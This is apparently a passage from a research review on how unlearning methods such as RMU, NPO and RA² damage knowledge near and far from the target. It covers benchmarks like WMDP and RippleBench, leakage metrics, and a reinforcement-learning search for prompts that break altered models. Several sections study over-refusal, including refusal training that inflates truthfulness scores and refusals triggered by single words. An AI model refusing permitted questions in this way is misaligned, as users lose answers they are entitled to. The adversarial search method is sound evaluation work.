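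The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs for Zephyr-7B.

| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU Perturbed | WMDP→MMLU | Bio-MNCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unmodified | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 64.1 |
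| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 53.1 |

On WMDP→MMLU, Zephyr-7B scores 26.4 points below the unmodified model with RMU and 13.7 points below it with RA², so RA² closes about half of the gap. On Qwen3-8B, the shortfalls are 28.5 points with RMU and 22.4 with RA², so RA² closes only about a fifth.

Even that fifth comes from RA² doing less general damage to begin with, not from better handling of the distractor. On Qwen3-8B, the hazardous question lowers RA²'s accuracy by 16.0 points from its ordinary MMLU score, and RMU's by only 12.8.

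The Bio-MNCP scores are less certain than the others. Scores from single runs, such as 42.2%, 50.0% and 56.3%, are all rounded multiples of 1/64, so the set probably contains only 64 questions. RA²'s lead over the unmodified Zephyr-7B would then be about two questions.

The main comparison also leaves out plain NPO. In a supplementary experiment on Zephyr-7B, NPO scored 45.3% on WMDP→MMLU, three points above RA². It forgot about as much as RA² but had a lower MMLU score (54.2%). Adding the anchors to NPO raised its WMDP→MMLU score to 49.1% and its MMLU score to 57.3%. The anchors thus seem useful, but RA² alone is not clearly the best way to use them.

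The strongest evidence for the anchors comes from an experiment in which Ling and colleagues pushed activations away from them instead of towards them. The model forgot just as much hazardous biology and scored slightly higher on MMLU (57.1% against 56.6%), but its accuracy on WMDP→MMLU fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. A developer comparing the two versions only by MMLU score would have picked the more damaging one.

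### Whether caution is the right response

A developer might want a model to react to mentions of the forgotten subject. A question about biological weapons is some evidence about the person asking, who could follow it with innocent-looking questions whose answers each supply a piece of a plan. Some questions are also hard to classify. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also serve as a weapon, and they consider it unclear how an unlearned model should respond.

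The correct answer to such a question has not changed, and giving it helps nobody do harm. Ling and colleagues' definition requires that the answer neither convey the removed knowledge nor help anyone infer it. An answer defining a keloid easily meets this requirement. So does a plain yes to the Botox question, since it gives no help in making a weapon, although a detailed account of how the toxin works might not.

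The altered models' failures also don't look like caution. Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green, after a note saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity review and requested no operational instructions. The RMU model, which had answered correctly without the note, wrote "This is a saaaa". Failures are harder to interpret in a multiple-choice test, where the score depends only on which of four letters the model picks. A model inclined to refuse would look the same as a confused one, so a tester who wants to give credit for caution needs written answers.

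The reply does not cover questions that need both kinds of knowledge. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions comparing Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Weasley twins resemble Merry and Pippin. Another language model rated the answers of models that had unlearned Harry Potter, and in more than 80% of cases it scored the information about *The Lord of the Rings* below 3 out of 5. But a model that has really forgotten the Weasley twins cannot make the comparison, so the ideal answer has changed and these questions are not distractor tests. Hu and colleagues gave no ratings for the unmodified model, whose sample answer wrongly said the One Ring is not a physical object.

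The case for caution is strongest for WMDP→MMLU, where the prompt contains a whole hazardous question, and weakest when a single term appears among the wrong options of an exam question. Even after a hazardous question, a developer who wants the model to withhold an answer can use a filter or refusal training, so that the user sees a refusal instead of getting a wrong answer. But refusals triggered by single words also cause damage.

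## How damage falls off with distance from the target

A damage curve shows how much an intervention costs, on average, at each distance from the target. SUITE's tiers provide a rough version for four small targets. For a target as broad as hazardous biology, a tester needs thousands of topics and a rule for deciding how far away each one lies. Rinberg and colleagues define the curve as:

damage(d) = average of [U(original, c) − U(altered, c)] over all topics c at distance d

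Here U is a model's score on questions about topic c. The distance can be any non-negative number that reflects how closely two topics are related, such as the number of links between them in a knowledge graph.

A method that lowers scores by 50 points on 1% of topics has the same average loss as one that lowers them by half a point on every topic, but their curves of damage against distance from the target are very different.

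### How RippleBench builds the curve

RippleBench applies this definition to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions in four steps:

1. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 names the topic of each question. For example, a question about how anthrax toxin forms becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. The questions yield 584 different topics.
2. A search program converts every article in the English Wikipedia into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, it lists the 1,000 articles with the most similar embeddings. An article's place in that list, its rank, serves as its distance from the topic.
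3. Claude extracts facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions with four options each.
4. The original and altered models answer the questions, and the tester averages the difference at each rank.

The benchmark contains 352,961 different questions, with about 2,700 at each rank. Crowd workers gave more than 5,200 judgments on samples from the main stages, and these judgments broadly supported the ranking and the questions.

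Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using altered models that another group had released. GradDiff, RMU and RMU-LAT appeared in earlier sections. ELM trains the model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, and TAR trains it to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. The other three scramble or redirect the activations on harmful text.

All eight methods did the most damage near the target. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while GradDiff and TAR stayed well below the original model at every distance. In an earlier version of the benchmark, GradDiff and TAR each lost more than a quarter of the original accuracy at the first rank. Yet previous tests of these methods on MMLU had shown only minimal losses.

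When Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, the curves were nearly identical across models, so their shape seems to depend more on the method than on the model. The shape also depends on how long training runs. RMU's accuracy fell steadily over eight checkpoints, while ELM's fell and then partly recovered. Methods that removed more knowledge near the target also tended to remove more at rank 500, so part of the difference between two curves may reflect how much each method removed.

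Accuracy was much higher on the nearest Wikipedia questions than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the concepts mostly intact. That conclusion is hard to accept for RMU, because its training data consists of research papers and doesn't include WMDP's questions. The gap may also exist because encyclopedia facts are more elementary than the expert knowledge WMDP tests.

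### Why rank is a poor measure of distance

Rank counts how many articles are closer to the topic, but it does not show how close any of them is. These are some of the articles that the search program found:

| Rank | Horizontal gene transfer | 2001 anthrax attacks | Agent Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Homologous recombination | Anthrax weaponization | Agent Orange (album) |
| 3 | Sequence alignment | *Bacillus anthracis* | Rainbow Herbicides |
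| 7 | Metabolic network modelling | 23andMe data leak | Orange (colour) |

A topic in a field with many articles, such as viruses, may still have closely related articles at rank 200. For the anthrax attacks, there are none left by rank 7, where the article is about a leak of genetic data. The nearest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album with the same name.

The revised RippleBench therefore plots its main results against the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This fixes the problem of crowded fields, because a loosely related article gets a low similarity even if it ranks third. Double meanings remain a problem because the same embeddings rank the album first.

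A less obvious weakness is that the 584 topics share many neighbours. Across all topics and ranks, the benchmark uses its 352,961 questions about 2.7 million times, or nearly eight times each on average. The article on the mumps virus has rank 6 for one topic and could have rank 600 for another, and would then count at both distances. The altered models had unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, so the damage at rank 600 includes damage to articles that are close to another part of the target. This makes the curve flatter and the damage seem to reach further than it does. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid this. Rinberg and colleagues considered doing so but chose the simpler method.

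Like any comparison with the original model, the curve does not show how much of the loss was avoidable. There is no ideal shape to compare it with, so a flat curve could mean excessive damage in one application and acceptable suppression in another.

### Perplexity and accuracy disagree

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the effects of unlearning at only three distances from the target, but for 100 forget sets. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by their embeddings and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. After unlearning each set separately, they measured perplexity on the forgotten passages, on other passages from the same topic, and on passages from the other nine topics. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL.

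In all six combinations, perplexity rose most on the forgotten passages, less on the same topic and least on other topics. To express how far the damage spreads, Su and colleagues divide one logarithm by another:

leakage = ln(perplexity after / before, elsewhere) / ln(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)

The logarithms turn the perplexity ratios back into increases in average loss. Leakage is 0 if loss rises only on the forget set, 1 if it rises equally on other text, and above 1 if it rises more on other text.

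The tests of Llama with gradient ascent also included multiple-choice questions written about the passages. The last two columns show the leakage formula applied to the average perplexity ratios, and each accuracy loss divided by the accuracy loss on the forget set.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy loss (points) | Leakage by perplexity | Leakage by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 9.3 | 1 | 1 |
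| Same topic | 3.49 | 3.6 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 2.9 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

For the same topic, leakage measured by perplexity is ln 3.49 / ln 4.97 ≈ 1.25 / 1.60 ≈ 0.78. Measured by accuracy, it is 3.6 / 9.3 ≈ 0.39, half as much. A developer who accepts leakage of up to 0.5 would reject this model based on perplexity but approve it based on accuracy.

Damage declines gradually with distance when measured by perplexity, but when measured by accuracy, most of the decline comes between the forget set and the rest of its topic, and the curve is nearly flat after that. One likely reason is that gradient ascent makes every word of a passage less probable, including words that carry no facts, while accuracy changes only when a wrong option becomes more probable than the right one. Even on the forgotten passages, the model still answered 52.1% of the questions correctly, down from 61.4%.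 Accuracy is the better guide to what users would lose, but these accuracy figures come from only one model and one method.

Leakage is also unreliable when a method forgets very little. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65. When that factor is 1.05, leakage is 0.61 if perplexity elsewhere rises by a factor of 1.03 and 0.80 if it rises by a factor of 1.04, although the two outcomes are practically the same.

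### Predicting the damage in advance

If distance determines damage, a developer should be able to estimate the damage before unlearning anything. Su and colleagues tested this by computing 80 features for each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, including text length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. They then used three standard regression methods to predict leakage from these features.

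The predictions were fairly good on topics outside the training data. When the experimenters left out each of nine topics in turn, the best regression method for each combination explained 53% to 87% of the variation in leakage. On a tenth topic, the best method explained 58% to 89%. But a developer would not know in advance which regression method would work best. For Qwen with gradient ascent, one method explained 87% of the variation in the first test but only 26% on the tenth topic.

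The paper gives conflicting figures for how well the predictions rank the pairs from least to most damaged. The text reports a rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent, but a table for Llama gives 0.54 for what seems to be the same test. On Llama, the predictions for gradient ascent explained 82% of the variation, which implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90. That is more consistent with 0.93 than with 0.54, unless a few extreme pairs account for most of the correlation.

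The distance between average embeddings was the most useful single feature. For UNDIAL, the distance and similarity between the averages alone gave a rank correlation of 0.60, as good as all 80 features together. For NPO, they gave 0.35, compared with 0.56 for all 80.

The main drawback is that training the predictor took 90 unlearning runs with the same model and method, so it saves work only for a developer who expects to compare many forget sets.

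### Why nearness matters

Dolgova and Stich explain the effect of nearness using linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a list of features x, and the prediction is the inner product of x with the weights (the sum of each feature times its weight). To unlearn one example, x_f, gradient ascent adds a multiple of x_f to the weights at every step. The prediction for any other example, x_q, then shifts in proportion to the inner product ⟨x_q, x_f⟩, so it does not change if that product is zero.

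For examples of length 1, the inner product equals the cosine similarity, and the total shift after T steps is

shift = ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ × ((1 + 2η)^T − 1) × e

where η is the step size and e is the model's original error on x_f. With η = 0.05 and ten steps, the middle factor is 1.1¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.59. An example with similarity 0.9 shifts by 1.43e, and one with similarity 0.3 shifts by 0.48e. The model's loss is the squared error, so on average the shifts add about 2.06e² and 0.23e². The closer example costs nine times as much, though it is only three times as similar.

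Dolgova and Stich prove the general result for retained examples, measured against a model retrained without x_f:

excess loss ≈ ⟨x_q, x_f⟩² × c × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c depends on the deleted example, the step size and the number of steps, but not on x_q. The square makes the curve steep near the target. The factor c grows exponentially with the number of steps, so running gradient ascent longer raises the damage at every distance.

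Experiments on real networks, which are not linear, show a similar pattern, with more damage to retained data that resembles the forgotten data. Dolgova and Stich trained an image classifier on 100 kinds of object, then used gradient ascent to make it forget half of the couch pictures. Its accuracy was 1.3 points below a retrained model's on all retained pictures, but 33.1 points below on the retained couches. In language models, *GONE* found that answer probability differed by 10% between the retained facts least and most similar to the forgotten ones.

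### What training on retained examples repairs

Most unlearning methods also train on retained examples to limit the damage. Dolgova and Stich show that this can completely repair the damage on those examples and still leave it on similar ones. Their proof covers random labelling, which gives each forgotten example a new coin-flip label at every step and so pushes the model towards 50% confidence on it.

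For example, suppose a two-feature model turns the inner product of features and weights into a probability, and it must retain the example (1, 0) but forget (0.8, 0.6). Retraining on only the retained example gives weights of (2, 0). The model is then 88% confident on that example and, because the two are similar, 83% confident on the deleted one. Training fully on the retained example while randomly labelling the deleted one instead gives weights of about (2, −2.67).

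| Example | Retrained model | Random labelling plus retain training |
|---|---|---|
| Retained (1, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| Deleted (0.8, 0.6) | 83% | 50% |
| New, halfway between (0.9, 0.3) | 86% | 73% |

Testing the model on the retained example would show no damage. The model has lost 13 points on the new example because that example lies partly in the direction of the deleted one, where the random labels set the model's output at the wrong level. More training on the retained example cannot repair this loss, since the model already gets that example exactly right.

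This pattern fits GradDiff's losses on SUITE's new questions from the same tiers it had trained on. In the couch experiment, random labelling left accuracy 11.4 points below the retrained model's on retained couches and 0.6 points above it on unseen couches, the reverse of what the theory suggests. However, accuracy on unseen couches varied by five or six points between runs, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

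The theory implies that the labels for forgotten examples should be closer to what a retrained model would predict. Dolgova and Stich approximate those predictions with a small network trained on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones. Using these approximations as labels reduced the shortfall on retained couches to 2.2 points, but a 6.6-point shortfall remained on unseen ones.

A simpler remedy is to choose the retained examples by distance. Xu, Qu and colleagues (*What Should LLMs Forget*, 2026) sample the examples nearest the forget set more often. The sampling weight falls steadily with distance and reaches the normal level at the edge of a chosen neighbourhood. On RWKU's neighbour questions, this raised the score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, and forgetting hardly changed. The original model scored 87.6, so closer sampling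 recovered about a quarter of the drop.

### Testing entanglement directly

A correlation between similarity and damage does not prove that entanglement causes the damage, because similar topics may also share vocabulary, question forms or difficulty. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether entanglement is the cause by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

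They trained six language models with 254 million weights each on the English Wikipedia. They used selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns from biology articles to a small group of weights, for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of each model's training. Three measures of the models' activations confirmed that biology grew more separate from other subjects as this share increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

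Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology with three methods: weighted gradient ascent (WGA), weight divergence regularization (WDR) and RMU. WGA concentrates on words the model predicts confidently, while WDR pushes the weights away from their original values. Both also train on retained text. To compare the models at equal forgetting, they looked at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, a 49% rise in perplexity.

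| Method | Damage to unrelated articles in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The unlearning methods never trained on the articles in the last column, so these are the harder test. WGA gives strong evidence on both groups of articles. RMU's fourfold difference matters less in practice because its damage to unrelated articles was about a hundredth of WDR's.

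Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. The most obvious other change is in where the model stores its knowledge of biology, since masking assigns that knowledge to particular weights. The unlearning methods were run without information about which weights those were, but knowledge concentrated in one place might still be easier to remove. The experiment is good evidence that a model's internal organization affects collateral damage, but somewhat weaker evidence that entanglement alone is responsible.

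### Where similarity predicts poorly

In some experiments, the expected link between similarity and damage is clear only for the target's nearest neighbour. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) describes an image classifier that lost 75% of its accuracy on lions after forgetting tigers. Across 25 retained classes, similarity to tigers correlated with accuracy loss at 0.76, but most of that correlation came from lions, and its strength varied between targets.

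The largest test of whether similarity predicts damage used an image-generation model. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) used three methods to remove each of 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each of the 900 resulting models then generated images of all 100 items in its group. None of four similarity measures predicted any of five damage measures well across all groups and methods. One of the clearer relationships was a correlation of −0.278 between similarity and image quality after unlearning for scenes, which explains only about 8% of the variation.

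Yet for the same method and group, the most similar scene was among the five worst affected for 56 of the 100 targets, compared with about five expected by chance. Similarity can therefore help a tester find the items most at risk, even if it is a poor guide to the rest of the curve. Noise may also have weakened the correlations. For people and scenes, Benitez Pereira and colleagues accidentally used different random seeds before and after unlearning, so some of the measured differences were not caused by forgetting.

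The choice of retained examples can affect damage more than similarity to the target does. In a smaller experiment, Benitez Pereira and colleagues removed "football field" with three different retain sets. The table shows the change in a score that measures how well an image matches its description.

| Scene | Standard retain set | Only sports scenes | No sports scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
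| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Ocean | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

A basketball court is equally similar to a football field in all three columns, but the damage to it ranges from almost nothing to more than the target lost. The sports-only retain set included the sports courts, so their survival is consistent with the theory that retain training repairs the examples it uses. This result does not show whether sports scenes outside the set would also survive.

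Scientific claims provide an even sharper exception. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from computer science papers and unlearned only the first set. If damage followed the subject, the second set should have suffered most after the first. After GradDiff on the language model OLMo-3-7B, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

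| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First set on the claims (unlearned) | 94.2 | 58.2 |
| Second set on the same claims | 89.2 | 88.2 |
| Other content of the same papers | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Papers that they cite | 90.8 | 84.2 |

The second set lost about a point, while questions the model was supposed to keep answering correctly lost 6 to 12 points. The format of the answers may explain part of this. The altered model got 67% of the true/false questions in the first set wrong and none in the second. In the example Paul and colleagues print, the two true/false questions about a claim have opposite answers. If the answers are "true" throughout the first set and "false" throughout the second, the model may have learned to avoid answering "true" without forgetting the claims.

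Forgetting sometimes spreads between the two sets. On claims from medical papers, NPO with retain training cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the second set from 56.5% to 15.4%, but its MMLU score also fell by 17 points. In most settings tested, the spread was more common for papers with few citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that the training data mention such papers less often, so the model's knowledge of them is easier to disturb. They also found that many of the errors under every method came from the same few retained papers. Both findings suggest that a damage curve should account for how well the model knew each topic as well as the topic's distance from the target.

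Damage can also come from text in the forget set that the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) divides a forget set into passages the model had memorized and passages it had never seen, then traces how gradient ascent on each part raises the loss on retained text. The unseen passages caused most of the damage. A developer can avoid this damage by checking what the model knows before unlearning and dropping the passages it never learned, however close they are to the target.

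## Losses that general benchmarks do not show

A model can lose most of its knowledge of one subject while its score on a broad exam barely drops, because few of the questions are about that subject. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, Zephyr-7B's 26.5-point fall in virology after RMU lowers its average by 26.5/57 ≈ 0.46 points. The exam may have no questions on a narrower topic, such as how countries monitor influenza, in which case losing that knowledge would not change the score.

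The format hides damage too, because a model that only picks a letter never has to write a sentence.

### Good exam scores from models that write badly

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget little-known historical facts, then compared its MMLU score with the quality of its writing. They gave the original and altered models the same general requests, and another language model graded both replies. The win rate is the share of requests on which the altered model did better, with ties counting half, so a model as good as the original scores 0.5. The researchers also measured the variety of word sequences in the replies, because damaged models tend to repeat themselves.

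| Model | MMLU | Variety of wording | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| GradDiff | 57.5 | 442 | 0.22 |
| RMU | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |

The models unlearned with JensUn and SimNPO have the same MMLU score, but the SimNPO model almost always wrote worse replies than the original model. The RMU model lost ten points on MMLU and still wrote much better replies than the SimNPO model, so a developer choosing between those two by MMLU would have picked the one that wrote worse replies. Singh and colleagues designed JensUn, but the contrast between RMU and SimNPO doesn't depend on it. They advise against using MMLU to measure how useful a model still is after unlearning.

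*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens. After NPO had removed hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave all four answer letters similarly low scores on a biology question, and gave higher scores to fragments of meaningless text. A multiple-choice test misses this because it compares only the letters' scores. On other subjects, the model can presumably still earn marks when the correct letter scores highest of the four.

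The same study compared NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The two methods scored similarly on MMLU (72% and 76%) and on multiple-choice maths questions (51% and 53%). But on maths problems that require a written answer, NPO scored zero and RMU scored 90%.

Some newer work therefore also tests the model's writing. *Learning What to Forget* reports repetition and win rate alongside MMLU. *ICU-Bench* (2026) removes knowledge in batches from models that process images and has a language model grade the altered model's replies. Models altered with gradient ascent scored close to zero after every batch.

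### Questions written from the forgotten texts

Written answers solve the problem of format, but a general test still has few questions near the target. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, therefore built tests around the forgotten material. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
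- The altered model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition separates damage from intended forgetting, but it counts forgetting as intended only if the lost fact is in the forget set. If a developer wants to remove all of expert virology and uses 200 papers to represent it, a forgotten expert fact that isn't in those papers would still count as a hole.

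Ko and colleagues looked for losses near the target by having a language model pick out keywords from the forget set and write a harmless question about each. For example, a text about making a bomb might lead to a question about how farmers use potassium nitrate. Another language model then removed invalid questions and any answerable from the forget set.

They tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B using 200 texts from WMDP's biology papers. Only 105 of the 1,000 questions remained after filtering, probably because the papers contain so much ordinary biology. They also used three other methods, GAKL, NPOGD and LLMU, to make Mistral-7B-Instruct forget 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. In that test, 161 of 200 questions remained. GAKL is gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retained text. NPOGD is NPO with retain training. LLMU combines gradient ascent and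 retain training with a third term that trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests.

GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer. The table below includes MT-Bench, a general test in which GPT-4 grades written answers. The last column comes from a search described in the next part.

| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Keyword questions with the lowest grade | Searched-for questions with the lowest grade |
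|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 31.7% | 82.3% |

The original models never got the lowest grade on the keyword questions. MMLU fell by at most 2.3 points, so it showed almost no sign of the damage. MT-Bench showed damage from LLMU and GAKL but hardly changed with RMU.

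### Searching for failures with a second model

Keyword questions cover only the neighbours that a tester thinks to look for. To find others, Ko and colleagues trained a second model, Llama-2-7B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. The searching model receives a harmless question and writes a new one, the altered model answers it, and a judge model sets the main part of the reward:

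J = V × (10G + (1 − G)c)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the answer is gibberish and 0 otherwise. For other answers, c ranges from 0 to 9, with higher values for worse answers. An invalid question scores 0, and a valid question that produces gibberish scores 10. Further terms reward new wording and new meanings, because the searching model could otherwise keep repeating one successful question.

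Ko and colleagues collected every question that earned the full 10 during this training. They collected 1,627 for RMU. Filtering for validity and overlap left 359, and removing similar questions left 75.

With the other three methods, the search found failures far from drugs and weapons, in subjects such as cooking, folklore and entertainment. With RMU, nearly all the failures concerned viruses, vaccines and epidemiology. The RMU model produced gibberish when asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. RMU's damage seems to be concentrated around the target, which fits its almost unchanged general scores.

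The failures also took different forms. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The LLMU model often wrote readable sentences about something else, such as a remark about raw fish in reply to a question about healthy teeth, so a test for repetition would miss many of its failures. Some of the failures fit the term "knowledge hole" only loosely. The NPOGD model began a sensible answer about how fat affects flavour, then wrote a string of ones, which is a failure of writing and not clearly a loss of knowledge.

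### What the 98.7% means

The 98.7% for RMU is 74 of 75 questions, all included because the model had already answered them with gibberish. The figure shows that these failures exist and recur when the questions are asked again, but not how common they are.

Ko and colleagues tested LLMU at three points in its training, and their results show that such a score is a poor measure of the amount of damage. The last two columns give average grades out of 10.

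| Training steps | Harmful answers | Keyword questions | Searched-for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 1.71 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 1.27 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 |

At step 600, the model answered keyword questions nearly as well as the original, which averaged 7.26. By step 740, more than a third of its answers got the lowest grade. The grade on searched-for questions was close to the minimum throughout, because the search keeps going until it finds failures. In the table, most of the damage near the target appears to have come from removing the last 4% of harmful answers, or two out of 50.

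Some of the questions found by the search may also fail the second condition. The filter did not check how well the original model answered them, and the original Mistral averaged only about 6 out of 10. One question is about what makes the model feel most alive, which doesn't really test knowledge.

The 45.7% is a better guide to frequency, because the language model wrote the keyword questions without access to any altered model's answers. But it applies to artificial questions about terms in biology papers, after a filter had removed nine tenths of them, and users may ask quite different things.

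To estimate how often users would meet a failure, a tester should draw questions at random from those that users actually ask, before seeing any of the altered model's answers. Both models then answer, and the tester counts the questions that only the altered model fails. Since few questions will be about the target, it makes sense to draw extra ones there and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 2% of users' questions are about viruses, and the tester draws 500 of those and 500 others. If the altered model newly fails 45% of the first group and 1% of the second, the overall failure rate is

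0.02 × 0.45 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 1.9%

Simply pooling the 1,000 questions would give 23%. The sample also has to be large enough to detect rare failures. Searching for failures is useful alongside the sample, since one confirmed failure disproves a claim that nothing else was lost.

### Repairs that brought back harm or left new holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model in two ways. The simpler way was to train the altered model on the holes they had found, either with ordinary training on answers or with a KL penalty for differing from the original model. The other was to add 600 questions found by search and 100 keyword questions to the retain set, unlearn again, and search for new holes, repeating this for three rounds.

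| Model | Harmful answers | Keyword questions with the lowest grade | Newly found questions with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, no repair | 0% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Ordinary training on the holes | 10% | 0% | 65.5% |
| KL penalty on the holes | 90% | 0% | 15.0% |
| Unlearning again, round 1 | 0% | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| Unlearning again, round 2 | 0% | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| Unlearning again, round 3 | 0% | 27.6% | 91.7% |

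The KL penalty repaired the most damage but largely undid the unlearning. Ordinary training was a better compromise, though it brought back some harmful answers. Repeating the unlearning kept the harmful answers out, and the first round greatly reduced failures on keyword questions. But the model still failed 62% of the 600 questions found by search that it had just trained on, down from 90%.

Ko and colleagues conclude that repairing old holes creates new ones. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the last column is high partly because the search selects failures, and the jump to 65.2% in round 2 could be chance. When they repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time training all the weights, the average grade on keyword questions was 5.24 with a standard deviation of about 2. They recommend predicting which knowledge is at risk before unlearning, as Su and colleagues later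 tried to do.

### Invented answers after counterfactual unlearning

Some unlearning methods replace the target with false information, such as the claim that the novelist Stephen King was born in Beijing. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, found that models trained this way also invented more answers about unrelated subjects. They used RWKU's famous people as targets, then tested the models on HaluEval, a set of general questions for detecting invented content. The table gives the percentage of results free of invention.

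| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8 | 81.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 65.7 | 77.2 |
| NPO | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Training on refusals | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| DPO towards refusals | 91.8 | 71.5 |
| Training on false passages | 38.2 | 70.6 |
| DPO towards false passages | 44.9 | 33.5 |
| AltPO (DPO towards false answers) | 45.4 | 56.6 |

All three methods that teach false information lowered the score on both models, by as much as 48 points. Ye and colleagues describe this as a learned habit of fabrication, but their formal definition counts any departure from the right answer, so it does not distinguish a model that makes things up from one that has forgotten more. On Llama, these methods also did the most damage to RWKU's neighbour questions. Training on false passages lowered Llama's accuracy on those questions from 92.1% to 53.2%, while gradient ascent lowered it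 to 79.3%. On Mistral, the two DPO-based methods did the most damage, and training on false passages did about as much as gradient ascent.

The problem may be partly that the false passages contradict one another. For example, King is born in Beijing in one and in London in another. When Ye and colleagues made the false facts consistent, the model forgot more of the target (accuracy on it fell from 48.8% to 37.6%) and retained about as much as before. MMLU stayed between 62% and 63% for every mix of consistent and contradictory passages. They report no HaluEval score for the consistent version, so it is unclear whether consistency reduces hallucination.

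Refusal training raised Llama's truthfulness score from 70.8% to as much as 91.8%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, since a model that declines to answer cannot invent anything. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 with inventions. If it then refuses 60 of them regardless of what it knows, it will give about 28 correct answers and 12 inventions. The share of replies without inventions rises from 70% to 88%, although the model is no more reliable when it does answer and gives far fewer correct answers. Testers can reveal this loss by reporting correct answers, inventions and refusals separately. Refusal training does not always raise the score, and it lowered Mistral's.

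### Models that also process images

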